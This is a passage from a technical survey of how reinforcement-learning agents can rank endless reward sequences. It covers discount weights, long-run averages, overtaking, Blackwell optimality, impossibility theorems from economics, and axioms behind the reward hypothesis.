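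- With hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κ · delay), they tried values of κ from 1 to 3. According to Lamont and colleagues' conference abstract, the agent pursued the large reward when κ was below 1.8 and took small rewards otherwise. (The longer paper prints these inequalities the other way round, which conflicts with its own definition of the weights.) At exactly 1.8, the agent planned in every cycle to take one more small reward and then pursue the large one. It never began, so all 200 of its actions were inconsistent.
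- With power weights t^(−1.01), it took small rewards for about 100 cycles, then pursued the large reward at shrinking intervals and finally all the time. It earned 15,412 in total, with no inconsistent actions.

Lamont and colleagues conclude that the behaviour matched the theory, given suitable settings for the search, but the weights do not fully support this. The table compares the weighted value of six small rewards with that of the large reward if the agent pursues it at once.

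| Weights | Large reward | Six small rewards | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, rate 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 | Small rewards |
| Geometric, rate 0.4 | 10.2 | 6.6 | Small rewards |
| Geometric, rate 0.5 | 31.3 | 7.9 | Erratic |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | 100 | 7.8 | Small rewards, with plans to change |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 3 | 62.5 | 6.5 | Small rewards |
| Power, from cycle 1 | 163.7 | 9.7 | Small rewards for about 100 cycles |

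An exact planner would have pursued the large reward from the beginning at every rate except 0.3. The comparison is close only at 0.4, where delaying the large reward by one cycle would reverse the result. Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at 0.5 to a small difference in value between the two policies, but by this calculation the large reward is worth about four times as much.

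The endless postponement at κ = 1.8 also seems to come from the search. Over the ten cycles the planner considered, starting at once is worth about 101, and taking one small reward first is worth about 90. An exact planner would need a larger κ to postpone. At κ = 10, for instance, starting at once is worth about 19.8 and waiting one cycle about 20.5, so an exact planner with a ten-cycle limit would keep putting off the start.

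With an exponent of 1.01, power weights have an effective horizon of more than 10²⁹ cycles even in cycle 1, so they never made the agent too shortsighted to wait six cycles for the large reward. In their poster, Lamont and colleagues nonetheless attribute the change around cycle 100 directly to the growth of this horizon. The search may instead have undervalued the large reward because the agent reaches it in a simulated future only by taking the same action six times in a row.

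The experiment is therefore best seen as an early demonstration of time-inconsistent behaviour, not a precise test of when each kind of weight produces it. Later experiments use agents that learn. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* presents a deep reinforcement learning agent, which learns with neural networks and whose actions follow approximately hyperbolic weights. *Non-Exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* calls the results of such work promising but notes that most research still uses geometric weights.

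## Ranking endless sequences without discounting

Discount weights with a finite sum cannot be equal across all cycles, because infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity. A designer who wants a finite sum therefore has to let the weights shrink, even if late rewards matter just as much as early ones.

### The case for treating all times alike

Once μ accounts for interest and the chance of death, any further discounting is just a preference for earlier cycles. If a reward stands for winning a chess game, it is hard to see why a win in cycle 10 should count for more than a win in cycle 10,000. Economists ask the same question about people who live at different times. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) describes a long utilitarian tradition of equal regard for everyone, including those not yet born.

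Economists express the ideal as two requirements on a ranking of sequences:

- Sensitivity: if one sequence dominates another, it is better. Economists call this the Pareto condition.
- Impartiality: rearranging the rewards of finitely many cycles gives a sequence that is exactly as good as the original.

Impartiality can apply only to finite rearrangements. The sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … dominates 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so an infinite rearrangement turns one into the other. A ranking that treated all rearrangements of a sequence as equally good would rank these two sequences equally, which violates sensitivity.

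Positive discount weights satisfy sensitivity but not impartiality. At a geometric rate of 0.99, moving a reward from cycle 1 to cycle 101 reduces its weight by about 63%.

The main argument against impartiality is that it can require an agent to wait very long for a small gain. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 in every cycle, or nothing for a million cycles and 0.501 in every cycle after that. If the agent lives forever and all cycles count equally, the second option is better. But its running total only becomes larger after cycle 501,000,000, and someone who plans to use the agent for a year has no interest in waiting that long.

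### Long-run average reward

The simplest impartial criterion is the long-run average, the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m

as m grows. For Legg's first agent the average is always 0.5. For his second it is (m − 81)/m once the search is over, which approaches 1. The second agent is better by this criterion, and it would be better after a search of any finite length.

This patience comes from a defect of the long-run average, which, as Hutter observes, is unaffected by any finite initial stretch of rewards. An agent that earns nothing for a million cycles and 1 per cycle thereafter ties with an agent that earns 1 per cycle from the start. Even infinitely many rewards can have no effect on the average if they become rare enough. An agent that earns 1 only in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has collected about √m after m cycles, so its average falls towards 0, and it ties with an agent that never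 earns anything.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) raises the same objection for Markov decision processes and adds that the average can jump when the policy changes slightly. For example, suppose a button switches on a reward of 1 per cycle forever, and the agent presses it with probability p in each cycle. The long-run average is 0 if p is 0, but 1 if p is one in a billion, because the agent eventually presses the button.

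Another problem is that the average may never converge. Hutter gives the example of alternating runs of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the last: a single one, two zeros, four ones, eight zeros, and so on.

| Run just completed | Cycles so far | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
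| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |

The average returns to 1/3 after every run of zeros and climbs to nearly 2/3 after every long run of ones, so it has no limit. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, the limit exists for any policy that chooses its action based only on the current state. But a general policy may also depend on the cycle number, so even an agent that only chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 can produce the doubling runs.

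When the average has no limit, a designer can instead use its lower limit, the lowest level it keeps returning to, or its upper limit, the highest such level. But the choice between them is again arbitrary, and it can change the ranking. The doubling runs rank below a steady reward of 0.5 by the lower limit and above it by the upper limit.

With the lower limit, the result also depends on whether we average over chance or evaluate over time first. Suppose a fair coin decides at the start whether the agent receives the doubling runs or the same sequence with ones and zeros exchanged. The expected reward is 0.5 in every cycle, so the running average of expected rewards has a lower limit of 1/2. But whichever way the coin lands, the running average of the actual rewards repeatedly falls to about 1/3.

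### When averages and discounted values agree

In a 2006 paper, Hutter studies how the long-run average reward relates to an agent's discounted value at age k as k grows. Hutter proves that if the discount weights never increase from one cycle to the next, and the long-run average and the limit of the value both exist, then the two are equal. The theorem holds for every reward sequence, with no assumption about states or recovery from mistakes.

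For Legg's second agent, for instance, the value is 1 from cycle 91 onward, and the long-run average is also 1. This holds even at a geometric rate of 0.95, where the first agent has the higher value in cycle 1. The theorem concerns performance in late cycles, so an agent that maximizes discounted value from the start can still have a poor long-run average.

Either limit may exist without the other. What matters is how fast the agent's horizon, here the quasi-horizon Γₖ/γₖ, grows compared with its age:

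- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, a long-run average guarantees that the value converges.
- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the value guarantees a long-run average.

Power weights, including quadratic ones, meet both conditions. Geometric weights meet only the condition for the second guarantee, because their horizon is constant. A simple sequence shows why they lack the first guarantee. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a long-run average of 1/2. With geometric weights, the value in an odd-numbered cycle is

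(1 − α)(1 + α² + α⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + α),

and in an even-numbered cycle it is α/(1 + α). At a rate of 0.9, the value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 for ever.

Longer runs make the differences larger. The table gives the long-run behaviour of three sequences made of alternating runs of ones and zeros. One is another of Hutter's examples, in which each run is one cycle longer than the last.

| Lengths of the runs | Average | Value, geometric (rate 0.9) | Value, quadratic | Value, near-harmonic |
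|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

The average can converge only if each run becomes short compared with the agent's age. A horizon that grows in proportion to age then covers more and more runs, so the value converges too. A constant horizon eventually fits inside a single run, and the agent's value then depends on whether that run consists of ones or zeros. Near-harmonic weights have a horizon that grows faster than age, so they average over many runs even when the runs double in length.

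Hutter proves that neither condition on the horizon can be weakened. The requirement that weights never increase is also necessary. If every odd-numbered cycle has zero weight, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a value of 0 at every age, although their average is 1/2.

### Overtaking

Comparing running totals preserves the finite differences that the long-run average loses. One sequence overtakes another if its running total is higher from some cycle onward. If the totals are equal from some cycle onward, the sequences count as equally good.

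Legg's second agent has the higher running total in every cycle after the 162nd, so its sequence overtakes the first agent's. Overtaking also ranks 1, 1, 1, … above 0, 1, 1, …, because the first sequence's total stays ahead by 1. The criterion meets both requirements, because a dominating sequence stays ahead from the first cycle in which it earns more, and a finite rearrangement leaves the totals after the rearranged cycles unchanged.

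But overtaking leaves some pairs unranked. Compare 1, 0, 0, 1 repeated for ever with 0, 1, 1, 0 repeated for ever:

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second sequence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Neither sequence stays ahead, so an informed agent whose only decision is to choose between them has no policy that is at least as good as every other. The designer could settle for a policy that no other policy overtakes, and then either choice is acceptable. This is harmless here because the totals never differ by more than 1.

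Leaving the pair unranked matters more when comparing the doubling runs with a steady 0.5. The total reward from the doubling runs minus the total from the steady sequence is 1.5 after 7 cycles, −2.5 after 15, 5.5 after 31 and −10.5 after 63. These swings grow without bound, so two sequences can be unranked without being nearly equal.

Versions of overtaking also differ in how they treat gaps that shrink to zero. The total of 1, 0, 0, 0, … is always ahead of the total of 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, but the lead after n cycles is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The first sequence overtakes the second by the definition above, whereas the two are equal under a version that uses only the limit of the gap.

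### Blackwell optimality

Another approach keeps geometric weights but avoids choosing a rate. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some threshold below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every geometric rate between that threshold and 1. The mathematician David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962.

If an informed agent can choose between the reward sequences of Legg's two agents, the second sequence is the Blackwell-optimal choice, because it ranks higher at every discount rate above about 0.991. In Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's example with three actions, a reward of 11 per step starts one step later than a reward of 10 per step. The later reward ranks higher at every rate above 10/11, so the action that leads to it is Blackwell-optimal.

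As Grand-Clément and Petrik note, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest long-run average reward, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell-optimal. It might collect less reward than it could for the first million cycles, which doesn't change its long-run average but lowers its discounted value for any geometric discount factor below 1.

Comparing sequences at all rates close to 1 also settles the pair that overtaking could not rank. If the first reward has a weight of 1, the weighted sum of 1, 0, 0, 1 repeated exceeds that of 0, 1, 1, 0 repeated by

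(1 − α − α² + α³)/(1 − α⁴) = (1 − α)/(1 + α²).

This is positive at every rate below 1 and tends to 0 as α approaches 1. The first sequence ranks higher because each of these rates favors early rewards, if only slightly. For the same reason, 1, 0, 0, 0, … ranks above 0, 1, 0, 0, …, so the comparison is not impartial.

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof:

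1. It is enough to consider policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and there are finitely many of these. The value of such a policy solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in α.
2. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. It is therefore either zero at every rate or zero at only finitely many.
3. With finitely many policies and states, there is a last rate below 1 at which any two values cross. A policy that is optimal at some rate above this one stays optimal at all higher rates.

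The proof depends on finiteness. In the environment where an agent gains by postponing its single reward, the best delay grows without bound as α approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for every α close to 1. A general environment may therefore have no Blackwell-optimal policy.

### Criteria between the average and Blackwell optimality

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, study a ladder of criteria that Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969. They replace the rate α by the interest rate ρ = (1 − α)/α, which approaches 0 as α approaches 1. For a policy that chooses its action from the current state in a finite Markov decision process, the weighted sum αr₁ + α²r₂ + … has an expected value of the form

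g/ρ + b + cρ + …

when ρ is small. The number g is the long-run average, and b measures the head start or deficit that the average leaves out. For Legg's second agent, the expansion begins 1/ρ − 81, where 81 is the reward lost during the search.

A policy is d-sensitive optimal if no other policy does better when we compare these coefficients in order, up to the one that multiplies ρᵈ. With d = −1, only the average counts, and with d = 0, b breaks ties in the average. A Blackwell-optimal policy is d-sensitive optimal for every d.

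| Better sequence | Worse sequence | Difference for small ρ | Lowest d that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's second agent | Legg's first agent | 0.5/ρ − 81 + … | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, … | 1 − ρ + … | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 repeated | 0, 1, 1, 0 repeated | ρ/2 − … | 1 |

The criterion with d = 0 suits a designer who wants impartiality between earlier and later rewards. It is sensitive to every lasting difference in total reward, but not to moving a reward by finitely many cycles, which affects only later terms of the expansion. Every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every d and so meets this criterion.

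### How patient the agent may have to be

Two older methods compute Blackwell-optimal policies. One uses linear programming with power series in place of ordinary numbers and has no guarantee on its running time. The other runs in polynomial time but requires solving 3(n + 1) linear programs for n states. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either.

They propose solving a single ordinary discounted problem with a high enough discount factor. The existence of a Blackwell-optimal policy isn't enough to justify this, because other policies may also be optimal at the chosen discount factor but stop being optimal at higher ones. They prove that every finite Markov decision process has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. If the rewards and probabilities are rational numbers, they can also bound the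 threshold away from 1, because it is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and number theory limits how close together two such roots can be.

Allamigeon and colleagues sharpen the bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, they show that the threshold interest rate is at least

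1/(4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C),

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounded down. With 10 states, W = 1 and M = 10, C is 462, and any interest rate below about 5.4 · 10⁻¹³ is low enough.

One of their examples shows that such extreme patience can be necessary. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or make an attempt for a reward of −1. An attempt succeeds if nine steps in a row go well, each with probability 1/10, and any failure returns the agent to the start. Success brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Since the chance of success is one in a billion, the agent should keep trying only if its interest rate is below about one billionth, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly 700 million cycles.

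Methods whose running time grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α) are therefore very slow in the worst case. Grand-Clément and Petrik still obtain polynomial-time algorithms, because the running time of linear programming depends on the number of digits needed to write the rate.

The exact worst case is still unknown. For 10 states, the bound and the example differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. If transitions are deterministic, ln(1/ρ) must grow like the cube root of n ln n in the hardest known examples, while the bound allows it to grow in proportion to n.

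Allamigeon and colleagues also consider games between two players with opposed interests, where each state belongs to one player. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies for these games. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) addresses the deterministic case with smoothed analysis, which measures running time after small random changes to the input.

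### No numerical score meets both requirements

Average reward assigns numbers to sequences but fails sensitivity, while overtaking meets both requirements but leaves some pairs of sequences unranked. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, prove that no score can assign a real number to every sequence and meet both requirements. Economists already knew that no continuous score could do this, a result that goes back to Peter Diamond's 1965 work.

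The theorem can be proved with rewards of 0 and 1 alone:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, one for each cycle. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the sequence with reward 1 in every cycle n for which qₙ < p, and reward 0 in all others.
2. Let y(p) be the same sequence with its first 0 changed to 1. By sensitivity, y(p) has a higher score than x(p), so there is a gap between the two scores.
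3. Now take a larger number p′. The sequence x(p′) has all the ones of x(p) and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between p and p′. If it has a 0 where y(p) has its added 1, swap that 0 with one of the extra ones. By impartiality, the swap leaves the score unchanged. The sequence now dominates y(p), so x(p′) has a higher score than y(p).
4. The gaps for different values of p therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, which would give every real number between 0 and 1 a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the score cannot exist.

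The theorem also rules out complete rankings that are continuous, meaning that small enough changes to all the rewards never reverse a strict preference. Under such a ranking, every sequence would be exactly as good as receiving some constant reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and that constant could serve as the sequence's score.

*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) extends the result to overtaking. No numerical score can give the better sequence the higher number in every pair that overtaking ranks. In the proof above, x(p′) overtakes y(p) even without the swap, because its total eventually exceeds that of y(p) by more than any fixed amount.

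The existing criteria therefore each give up something:

| Criterion | Ranks every pair | Sensitive | Impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive summable weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lower limit of the average | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overtaking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better at every geometric rate close enough to 1 | No | Yes | No |

### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Things can be ranked without numerical scores, as words are in alphabetical order. Zame calls a ranking an ethical preference relation if it is complete, transitive, sensitive and impartial. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* reports that no such relation can be measurable, and that even if one exists, nobody can explicitly describe it.

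A ranking is measurable if the statement "x is better than y" has a definite probability when we choose the rewards in x and y at random. Suppose fair coin tosses decide every reward, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. A measurable ranking that met all the requirements would then lead to a contradiction:

1. By impartiality, rearranging finitely many cycles in both sequences never changes whether x is better than y. The Hewitt–Savage law, a standard theorem of probability, implies that such a statement has probability 0 or 1.
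2. The statements "x is better" and "y is better" have the same probability, by symmetry. They cannot both be certain, so both have probability 0, and two random sequences are almost surely equally good.
3. Almost all sequences therefore belong to one class of equally good sequences. But half of all sequences begin with 0, and changing that 0 to 1 makes each of them better. For almost all of them, the original and the improved version would both belong to the class, which is impossible.

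Definitions built from sums, limits and comparisons always give measurable rankings, so none of them can define an ethical preference relation. Proving that one exists requires the axiom of choice or a similar principle, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a rule for constructing them. Zame concludes that the existence of these relations is independent of the axioms behind almost all of formal economics and classical analysis. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by showing that any such ranking yields a non-Ramsey set, another object that mathematicians cannot construct explicitly.

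These theorems concern rankings of all possible sequences, and an informed agent may not need such a ranking. In a finite Markov decision process, the criterion with d = 0 is sensitive and impartial, and it always identifies a best policy. But the difficulty is serious for a designer who wants a single ranking for every environment.

### Ultrafilters and the price of completeness

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) shows what it takes to make a ranking complete in the related problem of deciding which of two agents is more intelligent from their performance in infinitely many environments. To avoid comparing infinite totals, Alexander admits only environments in which every agent's total reward converges. Each environment then counts as a vote for the agent with the higher total, or for a tie.

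The difficulty is to decide which sets of voters win. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any rule meeting some modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, there are other rules, and each corresponds to a free ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a list of winning sets of voters with these properties:

- Of any set and its complement, exactly one wins.
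- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

The ultrafilter is free if it contains no set with only one environment. It then contains no finite set, so a result that holds in all but finitely many environments always decides the comparison.

Alexander proves that the resulting comparison is complete and transitive. For any two agents, the environments divide into three groups, one for each verdict, and exactly one group is a winning set. If A beats B and B beats C overall, the environments where both results hold also form a winning set. A beats C in each of them, so A beats C overall.

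One drawback is that nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, because every proof that one exists is non-constructive. The comparison is well defined once we fix an ultrafilter, but we cannot use it to determine how two particular agents compare when infinitely many environments give one result and infinitely many others give a different one. The method also ignores the size of an advantage, so 10,000 in one environment counts no more than 0.00001. Some of its results are odd. For example, an agent that acts like A in environments whose first observation is an even number and like B in all others is exactly as intelligent as A or exactly as intelligent as B, even if it combines the strengths of both. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) nevertheless uses the same comparison, because theorems about it are easier to prove than theorems about Legg and Hutter's numerical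 measure.

The same device gives a complete ranking of reward sequences if the voters are cycles instead of environments. Each cycle votes for the sequence with the higher running total at that point. If one sequence overtakes another, all but finitely many cycles vote for it, so it wins. The ranking is therefore sensitive. It is also impartial, because a finite rearrangement changes only finitely many running totals. So if free ultrafilters exist, ethical preference relations do too.

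This ranking also conflicts with the claim in the abstract of Zame's paper that every ethical preference relation makes almost all pairs of sequences equally good. If we draw all rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the running totals of two sequences are almost surely never equal, so this ranking almost never makes the sequences equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, give a counterexample to Zame's first theorem but find that the remaining results, which form the core of his paper, still hold.

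When the first sequence repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, the votes follow a four-cycle pattern. Cycles 1, 5, 9 and so on vote for the first sequence, cycles 3, 7, 11 and so on vote for the second, and all even-numbered cycles vote for a tie. Exactly one of these three sets wins under any free ultrafilter, so completeness guarantees a verdict on this pair, but the verdict depends entirely on which ultrafilter the designer adopts.

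## Which preferences a sum of rewards can express

The criteria so far derive a ranking from a formula, such as a weighted sum or a running total. A designer may instead start with their own ranking of reward sequences, or of whole histories, and ask whether any weighted sum of rewards produces the same ranking.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a number, the reward, that the agent receives. Economists had already studied which preferences a sum can express when the sequences involve no chance.

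### Koopmans's conditions for certain sequences

The economist Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived a preference for earlier satisfaction from a few simple conditions on a ranking of endless consumption programs. His analysis had gaps. For instance, he never stated which programs the ranking had to cover. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, closed these gaps. For reward sequences, their conditions are:

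- Order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Sensitivity: in at least one case, changing only the first reward makes a sequence better or worse.
- Continuity: among sequences that are constant from some fixed cycle onward, small changes in the rewards never cause a jump in the ranking.
- Constant equivalence: every sequence is exactly as good as some constant reward.
- Tail robustness: if a sequence is better than a constant reward b, it stays better when b replaces all its rewards after a late enough cycle. The same holds for "worse".
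- Initial-tradeoff independence: if two sequences differ only in the first two cycles, their order does not depend on the rewards they share afterwards.
- Stationarity: putting the same reward in front of two sequences never changes their order.

A ranking meets all these conditions exactly when it orders sequences by

u(r₁) + αu(r₂) + α²u(r₃) + …

for some α between 0 and 1 and some continuous function u that is not constant. The ranking determines α completely, and it determines u up to a shift and a change of unit. To obtain a plain weighted sum of rewards, the designer records u(r) as the reward instead of r.

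Only geometric weights satisfy stationarity. With quadratic weights, Legg's first agent, who earns 0.5 in every cycle, ranks above his second, who earns 0.1 per cycle for 90 cycles and 1 per cycle after that. Putting the same 72 cycles before both sequences reverses the ranking, because the cycles in which the second agent earns 1 then carry 73/163 of the weight remaining after the shared cycles, just above the threshold of 4/9. Stationarity relates the rankings of two different pairs of sequences, both made from the same point in time, so a designer who uses calendar weights can reject it without making the agent inconsistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model, because people's violations of it prompted economists to develop hyperbolic discounting.

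Together, the conditions imply impatience, though it is not one of them. Suppose that u increases with the reward, that u(0) = 0, and that delay does not reduce a reward's worth. A reward of 1 followed by zeros is better than zeros forever, so it must be as good as receiving some constant reward c above 0 forever. But however small c is, enough rewards of c would outweigh a single reward of 1, so later rewards must count for less.

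HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* interprets sensitivity as an ethical condition that stops a planner from ignoring one generation's suffering because infinitely many others follow. It concludes that anyone who avoids time preference must implicitly violate sensitivity. This is true of rankings with a numerical score. Overtaking, however, is sensitive and treats early and late cycles alike, though it leaves some pairs of reward sequences unranked.

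Initial-tradeoff independence is more open to dispute than it looks. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, show that without it, conditions like Koopmans's yield only a recursive form, in which the value of a sequence is some function of the first reward and the value of the rest. They study rules under which the first reward counts only if the rest of the sequence is better than it. In one simple example, if the first reward is lower than the value of the rest, the value of the sequence is the average of the two. Otherwise, it equals the value of the rest.

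| Constant reward from cycle 3 onward | Value if the first two rewards are 0.8, 0.4 | Value if the first two rewards are 0.5, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Which of two pairs of opening rewards is better depends on the rewards that follow, so no discounted sum can reproduce the rule. Asheim and colleagues defend such rules on ethical grounds. They hold that a sacrifice by the present generation cannot make things worse if it benefits all later generations equally and the present generation remains better off than all of them.

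### Utilities for histories that depend on chance

An informed agent's policy usually determines a probability distribution over histories, or a lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four axioms for ranking lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
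- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, never changes their order.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when we can assign each history a utility so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher expected utility. If there are a best and a worst history, we can construct these utilities by assigning 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. Any other history gets the utility p for which it is as good as a lottery that gives the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise.

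This procedure treats each history as a separate outcome and ignores that histories consist of cycles. We can still write the result as a sum by rewarding the agent in each cycle with the change in utility over that cycle. But computing this reward may require the complete history. The reward hypothesis is a stronger claim if the reward can depend only on the latest experience.

### The same experience in front of two alternatives

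Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find the condition under which such a reward exists. They assume no rewards at the outset and take preferences over lotteries of finite histories as given. Let e be a single experience, consisting of one observation and one action, and let eA be the lottery in which e comes first and A follows. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires a number m(e) between 0 and 1 for each e such that, for all A and B, these two lotteries are equally good:

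- eA with probability 1/(1 + m(e)), and otherwise B
- eB with probability 1/(1 + m(e)), and otherwise A.

If m(e) is 1, both probabilities are 1/2. A fair coin then chooses between the two histories, and it makes no difference which of them e delays. If m(e) is 1/2, the lottery with e in front has probability 2/3. In terms of utility, the axiom says

U(eA) − U(eB) = m(e) · (U(A) − U(B)).

Putting e in front of both alternatives thus multiplies the strength of the preference between them by m(e), whatever the alternatives are.

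The theorem follows quickly. Give the empty history utility 0, let B be the empty history, and define the reward r(e) as U(e). The equation becomes

U(eA) = r(e) + m(e) · U(A).

Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three experiences gives r(e₁) + m(e₁)r(e₂) + m(e₁)m(e₂)r(e₃). Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference can be expressed in this form exactly when it satisfies all five axioms. The preference determines the multipliers uniquely and the rewards up to a positive scale factor.

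A constant multiplier below 1 gives geometric discounting, and a constant multiplier of 1 gives an undiscounted sum. A multiplier of 0 marks the end of an episode, so later rewards don't count. Quadratic weights can be expressed only if each observation includes the cycle number, because the multiplier in cycle k must be k/(k + 2).

Bowling and colleagues compare policies in an endless life by the lotteries they produce over histories up to cycle n. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point onward. When the multipliers are all 1, this is the overtaking criterion, which leaves some pairs of policies unranked even though the preference over finite histories is complete.

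### When a sum also needs a multiplier

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had reached a similar result from a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that putting the same past in front of two lotteries never changes their order. Memorylessness resembles Koopmans's stationarity but is much stronger because it also applies to lotteries. If we know only that putting e first preserves the order of deterministic histories, U(eA) could be any increasing function of U(A). If putting e first also preserves the order of all lotteries, the two utilities can differ only by a shift and a change of unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The shift is the reward r(e), and the change of unit is the multiplier m(e).

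*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* states that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if multipliers may exceed 1. This is true only if the multipliers are positive. A multiplier of 0 makes all futures equally good after e, whereas memorylessness preserves every strict preference between them.

*A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) gives axioms, including stationarity, for preferences over infinite streams of uncertain consumption. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they follow the expected value of u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃) + …, where xₜ is consumption in period t, u is a utility function and δ is a constant discount factor.

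A memoryless preference cannot always be expressed as a plain sum of rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between two methods and then between two tasks. The quick method has a reward of 0.2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the careful method has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The first task has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0.9. Taken alone, the quick method and the first task are the better choices. But together they have a utility of 0.2 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.7, which is less than the 0.9 of the careful method followed by the second task.

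This cannot happen under a stronger axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. It lets us replace the past in front of two lotteries even when each is only part of a larger lottery and the other parts differ. All multipliers then equal 1, and utility is a plain sum of rewards. Discounting can still enter through the environment, as a chance that the interaction ends. In the example, the multiplier of 0.5 would become a 50% chance that the interaction ends after the quick method.

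Multipliers can express some attitudes to risk. If a reward of r counts as 1 − 2⁻ʳ and everything after it is multiplied by 2⁻ʳ, a history with total reward S has utility 1 − 2⁻ˢ. A certain total of 1 then has a utility of 0.5, and a coin toss for a total of 2 or 0 has an expected utility of 0.375, so the agent prefers the certain total. It also prefers a new toss in each of 100 cycles to one toss that decides all of them, while no weighted sum of expected rewards can distinguish the two. However, every sequence with an infinite total has the same utility of 1.

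A taste for risk of the same kind needs multipliers above 1, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow but Bowling and colleagues don't. A square-root utility fits neither scheme. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.41, and an initial reward of 1 raises these utilities to 1, 1.41 and 1.73. The gap between the first two utilities shrinks to 41% of its original size and the gap between the last two to 77%, so no single multiplier describes the effect of the initial reward.

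An even stronger axiom fits goals where only the final result matters. Under this axiom, the utility of a history is the worth of its last state minus the worth of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples and contrast them with gymnastics and diving, where how one performs matters.

### Goals that depend on more than the latest experience

Suppose a designer judges a history by its worst cycle. The table compares three one-cycle histories before and after we put a cycle with a reward of 0.1 in front of each.

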